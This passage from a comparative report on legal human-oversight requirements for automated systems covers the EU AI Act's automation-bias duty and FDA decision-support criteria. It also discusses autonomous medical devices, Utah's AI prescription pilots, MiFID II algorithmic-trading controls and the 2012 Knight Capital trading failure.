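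*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, kept the registration requirement but shortened the entry. Providers no longer have to summarize in the entry their grounds for claiming the exemption. An outsider can therefore see which condition a provider relies on, but not why the provider thinks it applies.

Laux and Ruschemeier see a gap in this arrangement. An official can rely too heavily on a tool meant only to support her, but the four conditions do not mention automation bias. Once a system is exempt, the Act's oversight duties, including the one on automation bias, no longer apply to it. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest requiring providers to address this duty in their self-assessments. The Commission's draft, published ten months after their article, fills part of the gap by explaining what proper review involves. Unless authorities investigate how an office works,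 they will still usually have only the provider's description of that review.

### Oversight as a duty

If a system is high-risk, Article 14 requires the provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people responsible for oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
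- interpret its output correctly
- choose not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure

The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it. The provider builds some of them into the system and leaves others to the deployer.

This list does not require a person to approve each case. A welfare office that sends letters after an hour unless an official objects might satisfy Article 14, if the official has a real chance to understand and stop them in that time. But letters that nobody examined would still be solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier likewise argue that a decision can still count as automated under the GDPR when the AI Act's oversight duties have been met.

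Article 14 describes what overseers must be able to do, but not how often they must do it. Suppose an official has the training, time and authority to reject recommendations, but signs them all unread. Her employer could argue that it had formally met the requirements. The best reply is that Article 14 calls for *effective* oversight, which is hard to reconcile with approving every recommendation without reading it.

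The Act goes further for *remote biometric identification*, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing biometric data such as their faces with a database. This does not include a border gate that only compares a traveller's face with her passport photo, because the gate verifies an identity she has already claimed. If the gate also checks her face against a criminal database, the European Commission counts that as remote identification.

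Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on such a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This puts a human in the loop in the full sense. Separate verification is important because a second reviewer who sees that a colleague has already confirmed the match may defer to her.

The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these areas, a false match could lead to someone's arrest or removal from the country. For police searches of recorded footage, Article 26(10) prohibits basing a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the system's output.

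Article 26 contains most of the deployer's other duties. A welfare office using a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works and stop using it temporarily if the system may present a serious risk. It must keep any system logs it controls for at least six months. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

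People affected by the system have rights whether it advises or decides. The deployer must tell them when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. If the deployer bases a decision on the system's output and that decision has significant adverse effects on them, Article 86 also gives them a right to an explanation of the system's role. The Uber driver who could not obtain an explanation under the GDPR because a person had interviewed him might have had a claim under Article 86 if Uber's software had counted as high-risk AI.

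### Can the law require awareness of a bias?

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. It names no others, and the Act's drafting history does not explain why. They doubt that a duty to enable awareness of the bias is the right response to it.

Their first objection is that Article 14 places the duty on the provider, but automation bias arises in the deployer's office. The psychological research they cite suggests that this bias depends partly on the interface, which the provider controls, but also on workload, training, tiredness, accountability and the social environment, which are largely outside the provider's control. A warning on the screen will not do much for an official who has 90 seconds to check each claim.

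Awareness is also only one way to reduce automation bias. Giving officials fewer cases or a better screen layout may help them think for themselves without teaching them any psychology. Laux and Ruschemeier worry that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to notify people that the bias exists. They also worry that a provider anxious to comply might encourage overseers to doubt every recommendation, including correct ones, which could harm the people they concern.

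The other main objection is that the duty is hard to enforce. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single bad decision rarely proves that bias caused it. To show bias, researchers normally need many decisions made under controlled conditions, and recreating an office's review process as an experiment would be slow and expensive. The remaining option is expert witnesses, who could examine the training materials or check the logs for suspiciously short intervals between decisions.

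Even the experts may not know what the overseer should have decided. Laux and Ruschemeier give an example in which software selects three of ten female candidates for interview and four of ten male candidates. The women's selection rate is 75 per cent of the men's, below the provider's fairness minimum of 80 per cent. An overseer might still conclude that the process was fair. EU discrimination law does not rely on such a fixed ratio, so agreeing with the software does not prove that the overseer relied on it too much.

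Other parts of the Act address some of this criticism, though much of it is persuasive if the awareness clause is read alone. Article 14 requires effective oversight, and Laux and Ruschemeier themselves argue that a bare notice would not meet that standard. The remaining abilities on the list also require design work, because an official cannot interpret a score unless the screen shows what it means, or reverse a decision unless the software allows it.

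Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible that, under Article 26(2), deployers share the provider's duty to enable awareness of the bias, as far as they control its causes. An office that builds a system for its own use is both provider and deployer, so responsibility is not divided between two parties.

Enforcement also looks easier if the regulator focuses on working conditions. An official who receives 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, even without a break. A regulator could compare this with the time needed to read a file and conclude that she lacked the necessary support. It would not have to prove that bias affected her judgement in any particular case, and the logs might provide most of the evidence.

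Some deployers will also have to describe their oversight arrangements in advance, as part of an assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for these assessments until January 2027. Deployers will have to notify the authorities of the results, which regulators can then compare with the logs.

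These replies depend on a generous reading of "effective" and "necessary support". The Act sets no minimum time per case and does not mention workload. A court could decide that support means only training and technical help, in which case the objection about working conditions would largely stand. The 2026 amendments also weakened a more general duty in Article 4. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but need not guarantee any particular level of it. The competence requirement for overseers in Article 26(2) did not change.

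Laux and Ruschemeier would like the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The others were still in development, so there was still time to adopt the proposal.

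### The postponement to December 2027

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council adopted the amending regulation on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before that deadline. It postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The regulation attributes the delay to the late arrival of standards and the slow creation of national authorities. It did not change Annex III, the four conditions for exemption, or Articles 14 and 26.

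If a provider has lawfully supplied one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep supplying that model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030. A welfare office that installs scoring software in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the oversight duties apply. A private lender that installs a credit-scoring system in the same month has no such deadline.

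## Independent review by a clinician: medical software rules

Under the EU AI Act, having a person approve each decision does not change a system's legal classification. Under United States law, by contrast, software that advises a doctor can fall entirely outside medical device regulation if its maker gives the doctor the means to check the advice.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and many need its clearance or approval before they go on sale. If a program is not a device, its maker needs no permission and does not have to tell the FDA that the program exists.

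### The four criteria

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 takes software out of the definition of a device if it meets four criteria. In the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance of 29 January, the agency sets out how it reads them. The maker must intend the software to:

1. work without acquiring, processing or analysing a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor;
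2. display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline;
3. support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition;
4. enable that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The first two criteria concern data. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but the readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, so software that analyses them remains a device. Software that works from a radiologist's written report can qualify for exclusion, but software that analyses the scan itself remains a device, however carefully the radiologist checks its findings.

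The third criterion concerns who receives the recommendation and what form it takes. "Health care professional" covers anyone with a licence, registration or certificate to provide care, including nurses, pharmacists and clinical social workers. It does not cover patients or their carers, so software that advises them remains a device. Congress presumably relied on a professional's training to catch bad advice. One of the FDA's examples is a program that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose before a meal. The patient decides whether to inject it, so the program is decision support in the ordinary sense, but it is not exempt.

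The FDA accepts a list of treatment options, even a ranked one, as support for a professional's judgement. It regards a single specific diagnosis or treatment as a directive. Directives fail the third criterion, although the FDA now tolerates some of them.

### What the clinician has to be able to see

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- its purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
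- the data it needs, and why they are relevant
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the algorithm, with the data they used and the results
- the relevant facts about the individual patient, including any that are missing or unexpected

A program that lists treatments for kidney failure could meet this standard by naming the guideline it applies, showing how the patient meets the guideline's criteria, and pointing out any test result it could not find in her record.

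The FDA contrasts this with a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and the doctors who use it have enough time and training to assess the evidence. It is still a device, because the doctors cannot see which parts of the patient's record it considered or which variables drove the result. They also cannot tell whether the developers tested it on separate data, so they cannot judge whether it suits their patients.

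Complexity alone does not disqualify software under the standard. At an online meeting for industry in March, an FDA official said that a program built on a large language model may qualify if it sufficiently enables independent review (transcript, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). He did not address whether the model's own explanation of a recommendation would count as the basis for it. A fluent explanation might have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

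### Why urgent tools fail

The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's recommendation. It adds that urgency makes automation bias worse.

The guidance pairs acceptable programs with close relatives that the FDA would still regulate:

| The FDA does not intend to regulate | The FDA would regulate | What makes the difference |
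|---|---|---|
| Predicting a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event | Predicting that risk for the next 24 hours | Time |
| Recommending a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommending one for acute back pain after an injury | Time |
| Estimating the risk of death 90 days and a year after a lung transplant | Predicting death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care | Time |
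| Recommending an antibiotic from symptoms and medical history | Doing so while also analysing spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Data |
| Summarising a radiologist's findings and suggesting a diagnosis | Doing so while also analysing the image | Data |

In the first three rows, the software may be equally accurate on both sides, and a clinician makes the decision either way. The two sides differ in whether she could realistically disagree with the software. A doctor who learns that a patient has a raised ten-year risk of heart disease can look up the evidence and discuss it at the next appointment. If the warning is about a risk tonight, she will probably act on it before checking the evidence.

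The FDA said at the March meeting that some predictions of harm within 24 hours could still meet the fourth criterion, so the 24-hour example is not a fixed limit. It also said that software is not a device just because it is used in acute care. The guidance is clearer about alarms for life-threatening conditions, and it lists a sepsis alert as a device. A team building something like Duke University's Sepsis Watch today would therefore probably struggle to have it treated as decision support.

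The rule accounts for the urgency of the medical decision but not the clinician's workload. Chronic back pain is not urgent, but a doctor with 40 patients to see in a day may give the software's recommendation no more thought than an emergency doctor would.

### What changed from the 2022 guidance

The FDA published drafts of this guidance in 2017 and 2019 and a final version in 2022, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, the slides Faruq and Deoras (2026) presented at the March meeting. The agency issued a revised version on 6 January 2026 and another on 29 January with only a minor correction. The four criteria are part of the statute and did not change.

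The main change concerns single recommendations. In 2022 the FDA treated a specific output, such as a risk score for one disease, as failing the third criterion. It still does, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This policy covers all the programs in the left-hand column of the table. They are still legally devices, so the FDA could start enforcing the rules again without any action by Congress.

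It is less clear how a maker should establish that only one option is appropriate. The antibiotic example is surprising, since doctors can often choose among several suitable drugs. If a program shows only its first choice, the clinician has to think of the alternatives that a ranked list would have shown her.

The FDA also moved its discussion of urgency and automation bias from the third criterion to the fourth. This limits the new tolerance, which excuses only a failure of the third criterion. Because urgency now counts under the fourth, a stroke or sepsis tool that gives a single recommendation stays regulated.

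The move also changes the role of automation bias in the argument. Under the fourth criterion, the bias gives reason to doubt that a clinician can review a recommendation independently. The FDA's recommendations mostly address the risk that clinicians follow incorrect advice, rather than the risk that they miss what the software fails to flag. A doctor can check the software's reasons for recommending a drug, but has nothing to review if it gives no alert.

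### A test of what the maker intends

The fourth criterion depends on what the maker intends and discloses, not on what clinicians do with the software. Suppose a hospital buys a program that recommends drugs for high blood pressure. Each recommendation links to the guideline, the patient's readings and a summary of the evidence. The program meets the criterion even if the hospital's doctors accept every recommendation without ever opening the links. A rival program that gives the same recommendations without the evidence is a device, even if the doctors using it research every case themselves.

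Unlike the American test, the European data protection regulators' test for solely automated decisions depends partly on how the reviewer behaves. Under the American test, a doctor who neglects her review may face a malpractice claim or a complaint to her licensing board, but her neglect does not change the software's regulatory status.

There are practical reasons for this. The maker has to classify its product before anyone uses it, as under the EU AI Act. A regulator can inspect a label far more easily than thousands of consultations. Disclosure does matter, because clinicians cannot review reasons they haven't been given.

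The FDA can look beyond a program's label. It says developers may need to do usability testing, and it can ask for the results if it doubts that a program meets the fourth criterion. But it gives no specific advice on what the tests should show, and testing whether doctors can follow an explanation does not reveal whether they will read it in a busy clinic. The law also lets the health secretary bring software back under regulation, after a period for comment, if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. Either step depends on someone noticing a problem with a product that its maker never had to register.

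### Europe regulates the advice

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation has no exemption for advice that a clinician can check. In 2017, in a case brought by the French industry body Snitem and Philips France, the CJEU held that software which uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses is a medical device, even though it does not act on the body. The case arose under the older directive, but the regulation keeps the same approach. The FDA, by contrast, lists drug-interaction alerts among the functions that can fall outside device law.

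Rule 11 of the regulation then classifies software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions. The class depends on the harm that such a decision could cause:

- **Class IIa** is the starting point.
- **Class IIb** applies if the decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery.
- **Class III**, the highest, applies if it could cause death or an irreversible deterioration.

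In Europe, an independent body has to assess products in class IIa and above before they go on sale. The program for chronic back pain, which the FDA would not regulate, would need this assessment. It might belong in class IIb, since it can send a patient to a surgeon.

Under Rule 11, the class is the same whether clinicians read the software's explanation or ignore it, so the rule avoids the American difficulty over what clinicians do in practice. The drawback is that a maker can't get a lower class by making its software easy to check, because a program that shows all its reasoning falls in the same class as one that shows none if a wrong decision could do the same harm.

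In December 2025, the European Commission proposed revising Rule 11 so that software would start in class I, where makers mostly certify their own products, and move to higher classes according to how serious the patient's situation is. Some advisory programs would no longer need an outside assessment. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the proposal, and the 2017 rule applies until they adopt a new one.

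Rule 22 deals with software that acts. It puts a treatment device in class III, the highest class, if a built-in diagnostic function largely determines how the device manages the patient. The rule names closed-loop systems, which measure a patient's condition and adjust the treatment themselves, and automated external defibrillators, which analyse a heart rhythm to determine whether to give a shock. Software that only advises can also be in class III, under Rule 11, so European law does not treat advice as safer simply because a clinician decides whether to follow it.

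### Insulin pumps and eye screening

Automated insulin delivery shows why some medical software has to act by itself. A sensor measures glucose under the skin, an algorithm calculates how much insulin the patient needs, and a pump delivers it. A system that adjusts the dose every five minutes does so 288 times a day, including while the patient is asleep, so nobody could approve each adjustment.

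The first automated insulin delivery system that the FDA approved, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G in 2016, automated only the background supply of insulin. Patients still had to enter the carbohydrates in their meals, so the system acted without their input only between meals.

*Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown and colleagues, 2019) reports on a later system, tested in a trial of 168 people. Those who used it increased their time in the target glucose range from 61 to 71 per cent, or by more than two hours a day. The comparison group, who had a sensor and a pump without the automation, stayed at 59 per cent. The FDA authorised the system's controller in December 2019 and placed this type of product in the middle of its three risk classes, with special requirements. In Europe, Rule 22 puts closed-loop systems in the top risk class.

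In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that diagnoses retinal damage in people with diabetes without requiring a clinician to interpret the photographs. Staff at an ordinary doctor's office photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either a referral to an eye specialist or another test in a year.

The authorisation rested on a trial by Abràmoff, Lavin, Birch and colleagues (2018), *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease, and could fully analyse the results for 819. They compared the software's results with an independent centre's grading of more detailed images of the same eyes. The software detected 87.2 per cent of patients with more than mild disease, against a minimum of 85 per cent set in advance. It correctly cleared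 90.7 per cent of the others, against a minimum of 82.5 per cent.

About a quarter of the participants had the disease. Among 1,000 similar patients, the software would miss about 30 of the roughly 240 who had it and unnecessarily refer about 70 who didn't. A specialist would examine those 70 and could correct the error, but the 30 would be told they could wait a year without anyone having looked at their photographs. Because no reviewer would check the software's results before patients received them, the FDA needed evidence of its accuracy. The maker of a program that qualifies as decision support under the Cures Act does not have to give the FDA such evidence.

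### Utah's AI prescriptions

Utah is testing software that renews prescriptions for chronic conditions, a task the law normally reserves for licensed professionals. The software belongs to Doctronic, a health technology company. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title. The agreement runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. The service began in January 2026.

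The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The system checks a national prescription database, and she then answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in her health. If the renewal fits clinical guidelines, the system sends the prescription to her pharmacy. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. She can also request a doctor at any point.

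It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but cannot start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. The original list of 192 drugs includes vitamins and antihistamines, but also apixaban, a blood thinner, and flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms.

Doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy, so the system is decision support in this phase. For the next 1,000 patients they review every decision afterwards, and after that they review only 5 to 10 per cent of decisions each month. These later phases are autonomous execution, and a review after the patient has collected her tablets cannot stop the first dose. A pharmacist still handles each prescription, knows that it came from an AI system, and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

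The agreement also covers doctors who serve only as the *named prescriber*. The state will not discipline such a doctor for relying on the AI, as long as she has no direct contact with the patient or other providers. A prescription could therefore carry the name of a doctor who never considered it. Injured patients can still sue, but TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's own accountability. The state has since had the company's terms revised to clarify liability, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board.

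The main results so far cover the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives these figures:

- The system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations.
- When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two supported renewal in 97 per cent of cases.
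- The system passed the other 28 per cent of cases to a doctor, who considered 31 per cent of these referrals overcautious.

The 97 per cent figure is generous. A second doctor saw only the cases in which the first had hesitated, so her opinion could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and relied on the medical history its system had collected. The state has begun an independent evaluation. According to its slides, reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other.

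The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said on its page about the pilot that, after about three months, it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctors were still authorising every renewal, so this is reassuring only about the system and its doctors together. The sample was also small. If the results covered 250 requests, the system would have recommended about 180 renewals. Even if one renewal in 1,000 caused serious harm, there would be a more than 80% chance of seeing none in a sample of that size.

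The American College of Physicians has written to Utah's medical board with concerns about the pilot and urged it to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by physicians. In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill in the first phase. This addressed the immediate safety concern, but not what should happen when the reviews stop. About seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase. Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic would check only 10 per cent of cases in the second phase, but the agreement requires a review of all of them.

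Utah has meanwhile approved other pilots. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, counts four by October, run by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI. Legion's system also handles renewals, and must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects signs such as suicidal thoughts or mania. Nolla's goes further and issues first prescriptions, for acne, after a questionnaire and a scan of the patient's face, as Lund (2026) reports in *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*. Three of the pilots reduce human review in similar stages:

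| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before release | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients, by two doctors |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to 500 patients |
| Later checks | 5 to 10% a month | Monthly random sample | 10% a month, plus side effects and escalated cases |
| Agreement with doctors required | No figure set | Over 98%, then over 99% | 95% |

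Nolla also needs a record free of serious adverse events and the state's written approval before each new stage. Legion's thresholds, set by the Utah Department of Commerce, are higher than anything Doctronic has achieved. Even Doctronic's 97 per cent agreement would fall short of the first threshold, if the two companies measure agreement in the same way.

Utah can waive only its own rules, and the Doctronic agreement leaves federal law in force. The FDA's guidance treats software that makes recommendations to patients as a device. Nolla's face scan would also fail the first criterion. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene. An FDA spokesperson told the news agency that the FDA had not authorised any AI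 chatbots.

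## Discretion and order execution: financial rules

Utah's prescription software moves from advising to acting when doctors stop approving each renewal. In finance, people moved from advising to acting long before software did, because investors could always hand their money to a manager who traded without consulting them. Lawyers call this *discretion*, the authority to act for someone else without asking them about each act.

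Financial law also distinguishes, within the firm, between software that suggests trades to a trader and software that sets the terms of orders or sends them to an exchange. The rules on discretion protect clients, while the rules on trading software mainly protect the market from faulty orders. A single click can therefore change a firm's legal position under one set of rules but not the other.

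### Advice and discretion

The EU's main law on investment services is the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II). *Article 4 Definitions*, from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), reproduces the directive's definitions. *Investment advice* is "the provision of personal recommendations to a client" about one or more transactions in financial instruments, such as shares or bonds. *Portfolio management* is managing portfolios that contain such instruments "in accordance with mandates given by clients on a discretionary client-by-client basis".

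ESMA's *MiFID Questions and Answers* (2012) applies these definitions to a website that lists outside providers of trading signals. A client picks a provider and authorises the website to turn each signal into an order for her without asking her again. ESMA classes this as portfolio management because the client does nothing after signing the mandate. The classification is the same if she sets the sum to invest or the most she is prepared to lose.

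If the client has to confirm each recommendation before the website places an order, the service is not portfolio management, but it may be investment advice or simply passing on her orders. It is also not portfolio management if she sets the exact conditions for each trade herself, for instance by instructing the website to buy a particular share when it reaches a set price on a particular exchange.

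That last case differs from the usual idea of a human in the loop, because the order goes out when the price moves, perhaps while the investor is asleep, and nobody approves it at that moment. But she chose the share, the exchange and the price, so the firm has no discretion. A person also set the lender's cut-off score in advance, yet data protection law treats the resulting refusals as automated. Unlike the investor, who set a rule for herself, the lender set one for other people.

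The 2012 test still applies. In *copy trading*, a client's account automatically repeats another investor's trades. ESMA (2025) extended the test to copy trading in crypto-assets because the EU's crypto rules define advice and portfolio management in similar terms.

In the United States, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers people who are paid to advise others about securities, whether or not they have discretion over clients' accounts. Advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, an obligation to act in their best interest, even if they only recommend trades. Discretion matters more for brokers. The Act excludes a broker whose advice is "solely incidental" to the business of buying and selling for customers and who charges nothing extra for it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) said in 2019 that unlimited discretion over a customer's account is not incidental, so a broker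 who takes it on generally becomes an adviser too.

### The duty to check suitability

A European firm has to establish that an investment suits the client whether it recommends the investment or buys it for her with discretion. It has less to check when she places an order on her own initiative:

| Service | What the firm must check |
|---|---|
| Portfolio management | Suitability: the client's knowledge, finances, aims and ability to bear losses |
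| Investment advice | Suitability, as above |
| Executing her order for a complex product | Appropriateness: whether she has the knowledge and experience to understand the risks |
| Executing her order for a simple product | Nothing, as long as the firm tells her so |

Under the third arrangement, a firm that finds a product inappropriate for a client has to warn her. If she insists, ESMA lets the firm decide whether to go ahead, but thinks it may be prudent to have her confirm her wishes in a lasting form, such as a letter or email.

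The important boundary for the client is therefore between the second and third rows. American medical software can be exempt from device regulation if a clinician can review its advice, but a European investment firm still has a suitability duty when its client approves each trade. This makes sense because the client usually has less expertise than the firm.

Mondaq's *ESMA Updates Guidance on Investment Advice* explains that a recommendation is personal if the firm presents it as suitable for the client or bases it on her circumstances. A recommendation can also be implicit. An app that shows every user the same list of popular funds probably isn't giving advice. An app that asks a client for her age and income and then displays one fund in a large box at the top of the screen probably is giving advice, even if it never uses the word "recommend".

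*Assessment of suitability and appropriateness*, a British copy of the EU rules, makes the firm responsible for the suitability assessment even when an automated system provides advice or portfolio management "in whole or in part". *Automated advice*, from the EU insurance regulator EIOPA, contains a parallel rule for investments sold as insurance. A firm cannot defend an unsuitable recommendation by saying that its software produced it or that the client clicked "accept".

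### What counts as algorithmic trading

The second line depends on MiFID II's definition of *algorithmic trading*, in Article 4(1)(39). It has four parts:

- **"Trading in financial instruments."** The definition covers trading for clients and trading with the firm's own money.
- **"A computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders."** The examples are whether to start an order, its timing, price or quantity, and how to manage it after submission.
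- **"With limited or no human intervention."** The directive does not say how much intervention would be more than limited.
- **The exclusions.** Systems used only to route orders to trading venues, to process orders without determining any parameter, to confirm orders or to process completed trades are outside the definition.

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) rejects an argument that firms might base on the third part, that human intervention is extensive if a trader approves every order before it is sent. An algorithm still determined the order's price or quantity, and determining a single parameter is enough. According to the briefing, the exclusion for order processing applies only when people determine all the parameters.

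The resulting definition is broad. It excludes a router that only picks the exchange but covers one that also splits a large order into smaller ones. ESMA remarks that professional trading without computer algorithms is now the exception.

ESMA's reading gives the words "limited or no human intervention" little effect. If approving each order is not enough intervention, it is hard to think of what would be, short of a person working out the whole order herself. The briefing is not binding, and a court might give the phrase more weight. The argument for ESMA's reading is that the rules address the risk of a wrong price or quantity reaching the market, and the damage is the same whether or not a person approved the order.

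ESMA (2017) stated that algorithms that only alert a trader to an opportunity do not count as algorithmic trading, provided that the execution is not algorithmic either. A message that a company's shares look cheap would count as an alert, but a completed order for 5,000 of those shares at €20 that the trader can submit with a click would not.

Responsibility can be harder to assign when several firms handle an order. According to ESMA (2016), a firm that only passes a client's order to another firm, which then trades by algorithm, is not itself engaged in algorithmic trading. The 2026 briefing adds that if one participant's algorithm generates an order and another firm executes it, the executing firm is treated as trading algorithmically. The law firm CMS's commentary, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, finds it unclear how this would work in practice, or whether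 ESMA meant only outsourced trading.

### Tests, limits and the kill function

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) sets out the detailed duties and separates two kinds of algorithm. An *investment decision algorithm* determines what to buy or sell, and an *order execution algorithm* generates and submits the orders once a person or an algorithm has decided.

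The regulation's preamble exempts an investment decision algorithm from the testing requirements if its orders are "only to be executed by non-automated means and with human intervention". Article 5 accordingly limits several duties, including sign-off by a designated person before deployment, to algorithms that lead to order execution. The handbook of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) contains the same wording on the exemption.

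The exemption requires both human intervention and non-automated execution, and a click may satisfy only the first condition. A trader who reads a suggestion and telephones a broker executes the order by non-automated means. If she clicks and a system sends the order to the exchange, a person has intervened but execution is automated, so the firm probably has to test the algorithm.

The firm must check that an algorithm within these rules does not behave in unintended ways and keeps working in stressed markets. It must run these tests away from the live trading system. Before deployment, the firm must also set limits on the number of instruments, orders and trading venues. Once a year, it must test whether its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months.

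Other controls apply to each order on its way to the market:

- *Price collars* block or cancel orders outside a set price range.
- Maximum values and volumes stop unusually large orders.
- Message limits stop the firm from flooding an exchange with orders, changes and cancellations.
- *Execution throttles* disable a strategy after a set number of repetitions until a designated employee turns it back on.

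ESMA expects the limits required by the regulation to be *hard blocks*, which traders cannot override on their own. If a trader can release an order with a click, the block is only a *soft block*, which works as a warning. For soft blocks, ESMA recommends that the trader have to take an active step to dismiss the warning, such as retyping the order's details. The regulation allows a firm to submit a blocked order in exceptional circumstances, but only after its risk managers have verified it and a designated person has authorised it.

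Firms must also have a *kill function*, which lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. To use it selectively, they must know which algorithm and which trader, trading desk or client is responsible for each order. The trader in charge of an algorithm and a separate risk function both monitor the algorithm in real time, with alerts within five seconds of an event. Both provide human-on-the-loop oversight, and the risk function must be independent enough to challenge the trader.

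European firms' transaction reports to regulators separate deciding from executing. One field identifies the person or algorithm within the firm responsible for the investment decision, and another identifies the one responsible for the execution. A report can therefore show that a trader chose the shares and an algorithm bought them, or the reverse, but it cannot show whether a trader named as the decision-maker thought about the decision.

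### The American market access rule

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, covers brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange, including when customers trade through a broker's connection. It applies whether a person or an algorithm determined the terms of an order, so the European argument about how much human intervention is enough does not arise.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) summarises the main requirements. A broker's controls must be reasonably designed to prevent orders that would take the firm or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also be designed to prevent erroneous orders, including duplicates and orders with an implausible price or size. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply.

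European regulators have moved some way towards this approach. A firm that trades without algorithms does not have to install the full set of pre-trade controls, but ESMA still expects it to have a way to catch erroneous orders, such as a maximum order size.

### Knight Capital: 45 minutes on 1 August 2012

Knight was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its SMARS system divided customers' orders, or *parent orders*, into smaller *child orders*, which it sent to exchanges. A parent order for 1,000 shares might become ten child orders for 100 shares each.

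The SEC traced the failure to a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using nine years earlier, in 2003, but left on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted the shares bought or sold, which Power Peg had used to determine when to stop. Knight did not retest Power Peg afterward.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new software for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was to start on 1 August. The new code reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the code to one of the eight servers, and Knight had no procedure that required a colleague to check the work.

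Between about 8:01 and the start of trading at 9:30 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

When trading began, the seven updated servers worked correctly. The eighth activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders without registering that it had already filled the customers' orders. In about 45 minutes, SMARS generated millions of child orders from 212 small customer orders. These led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares.

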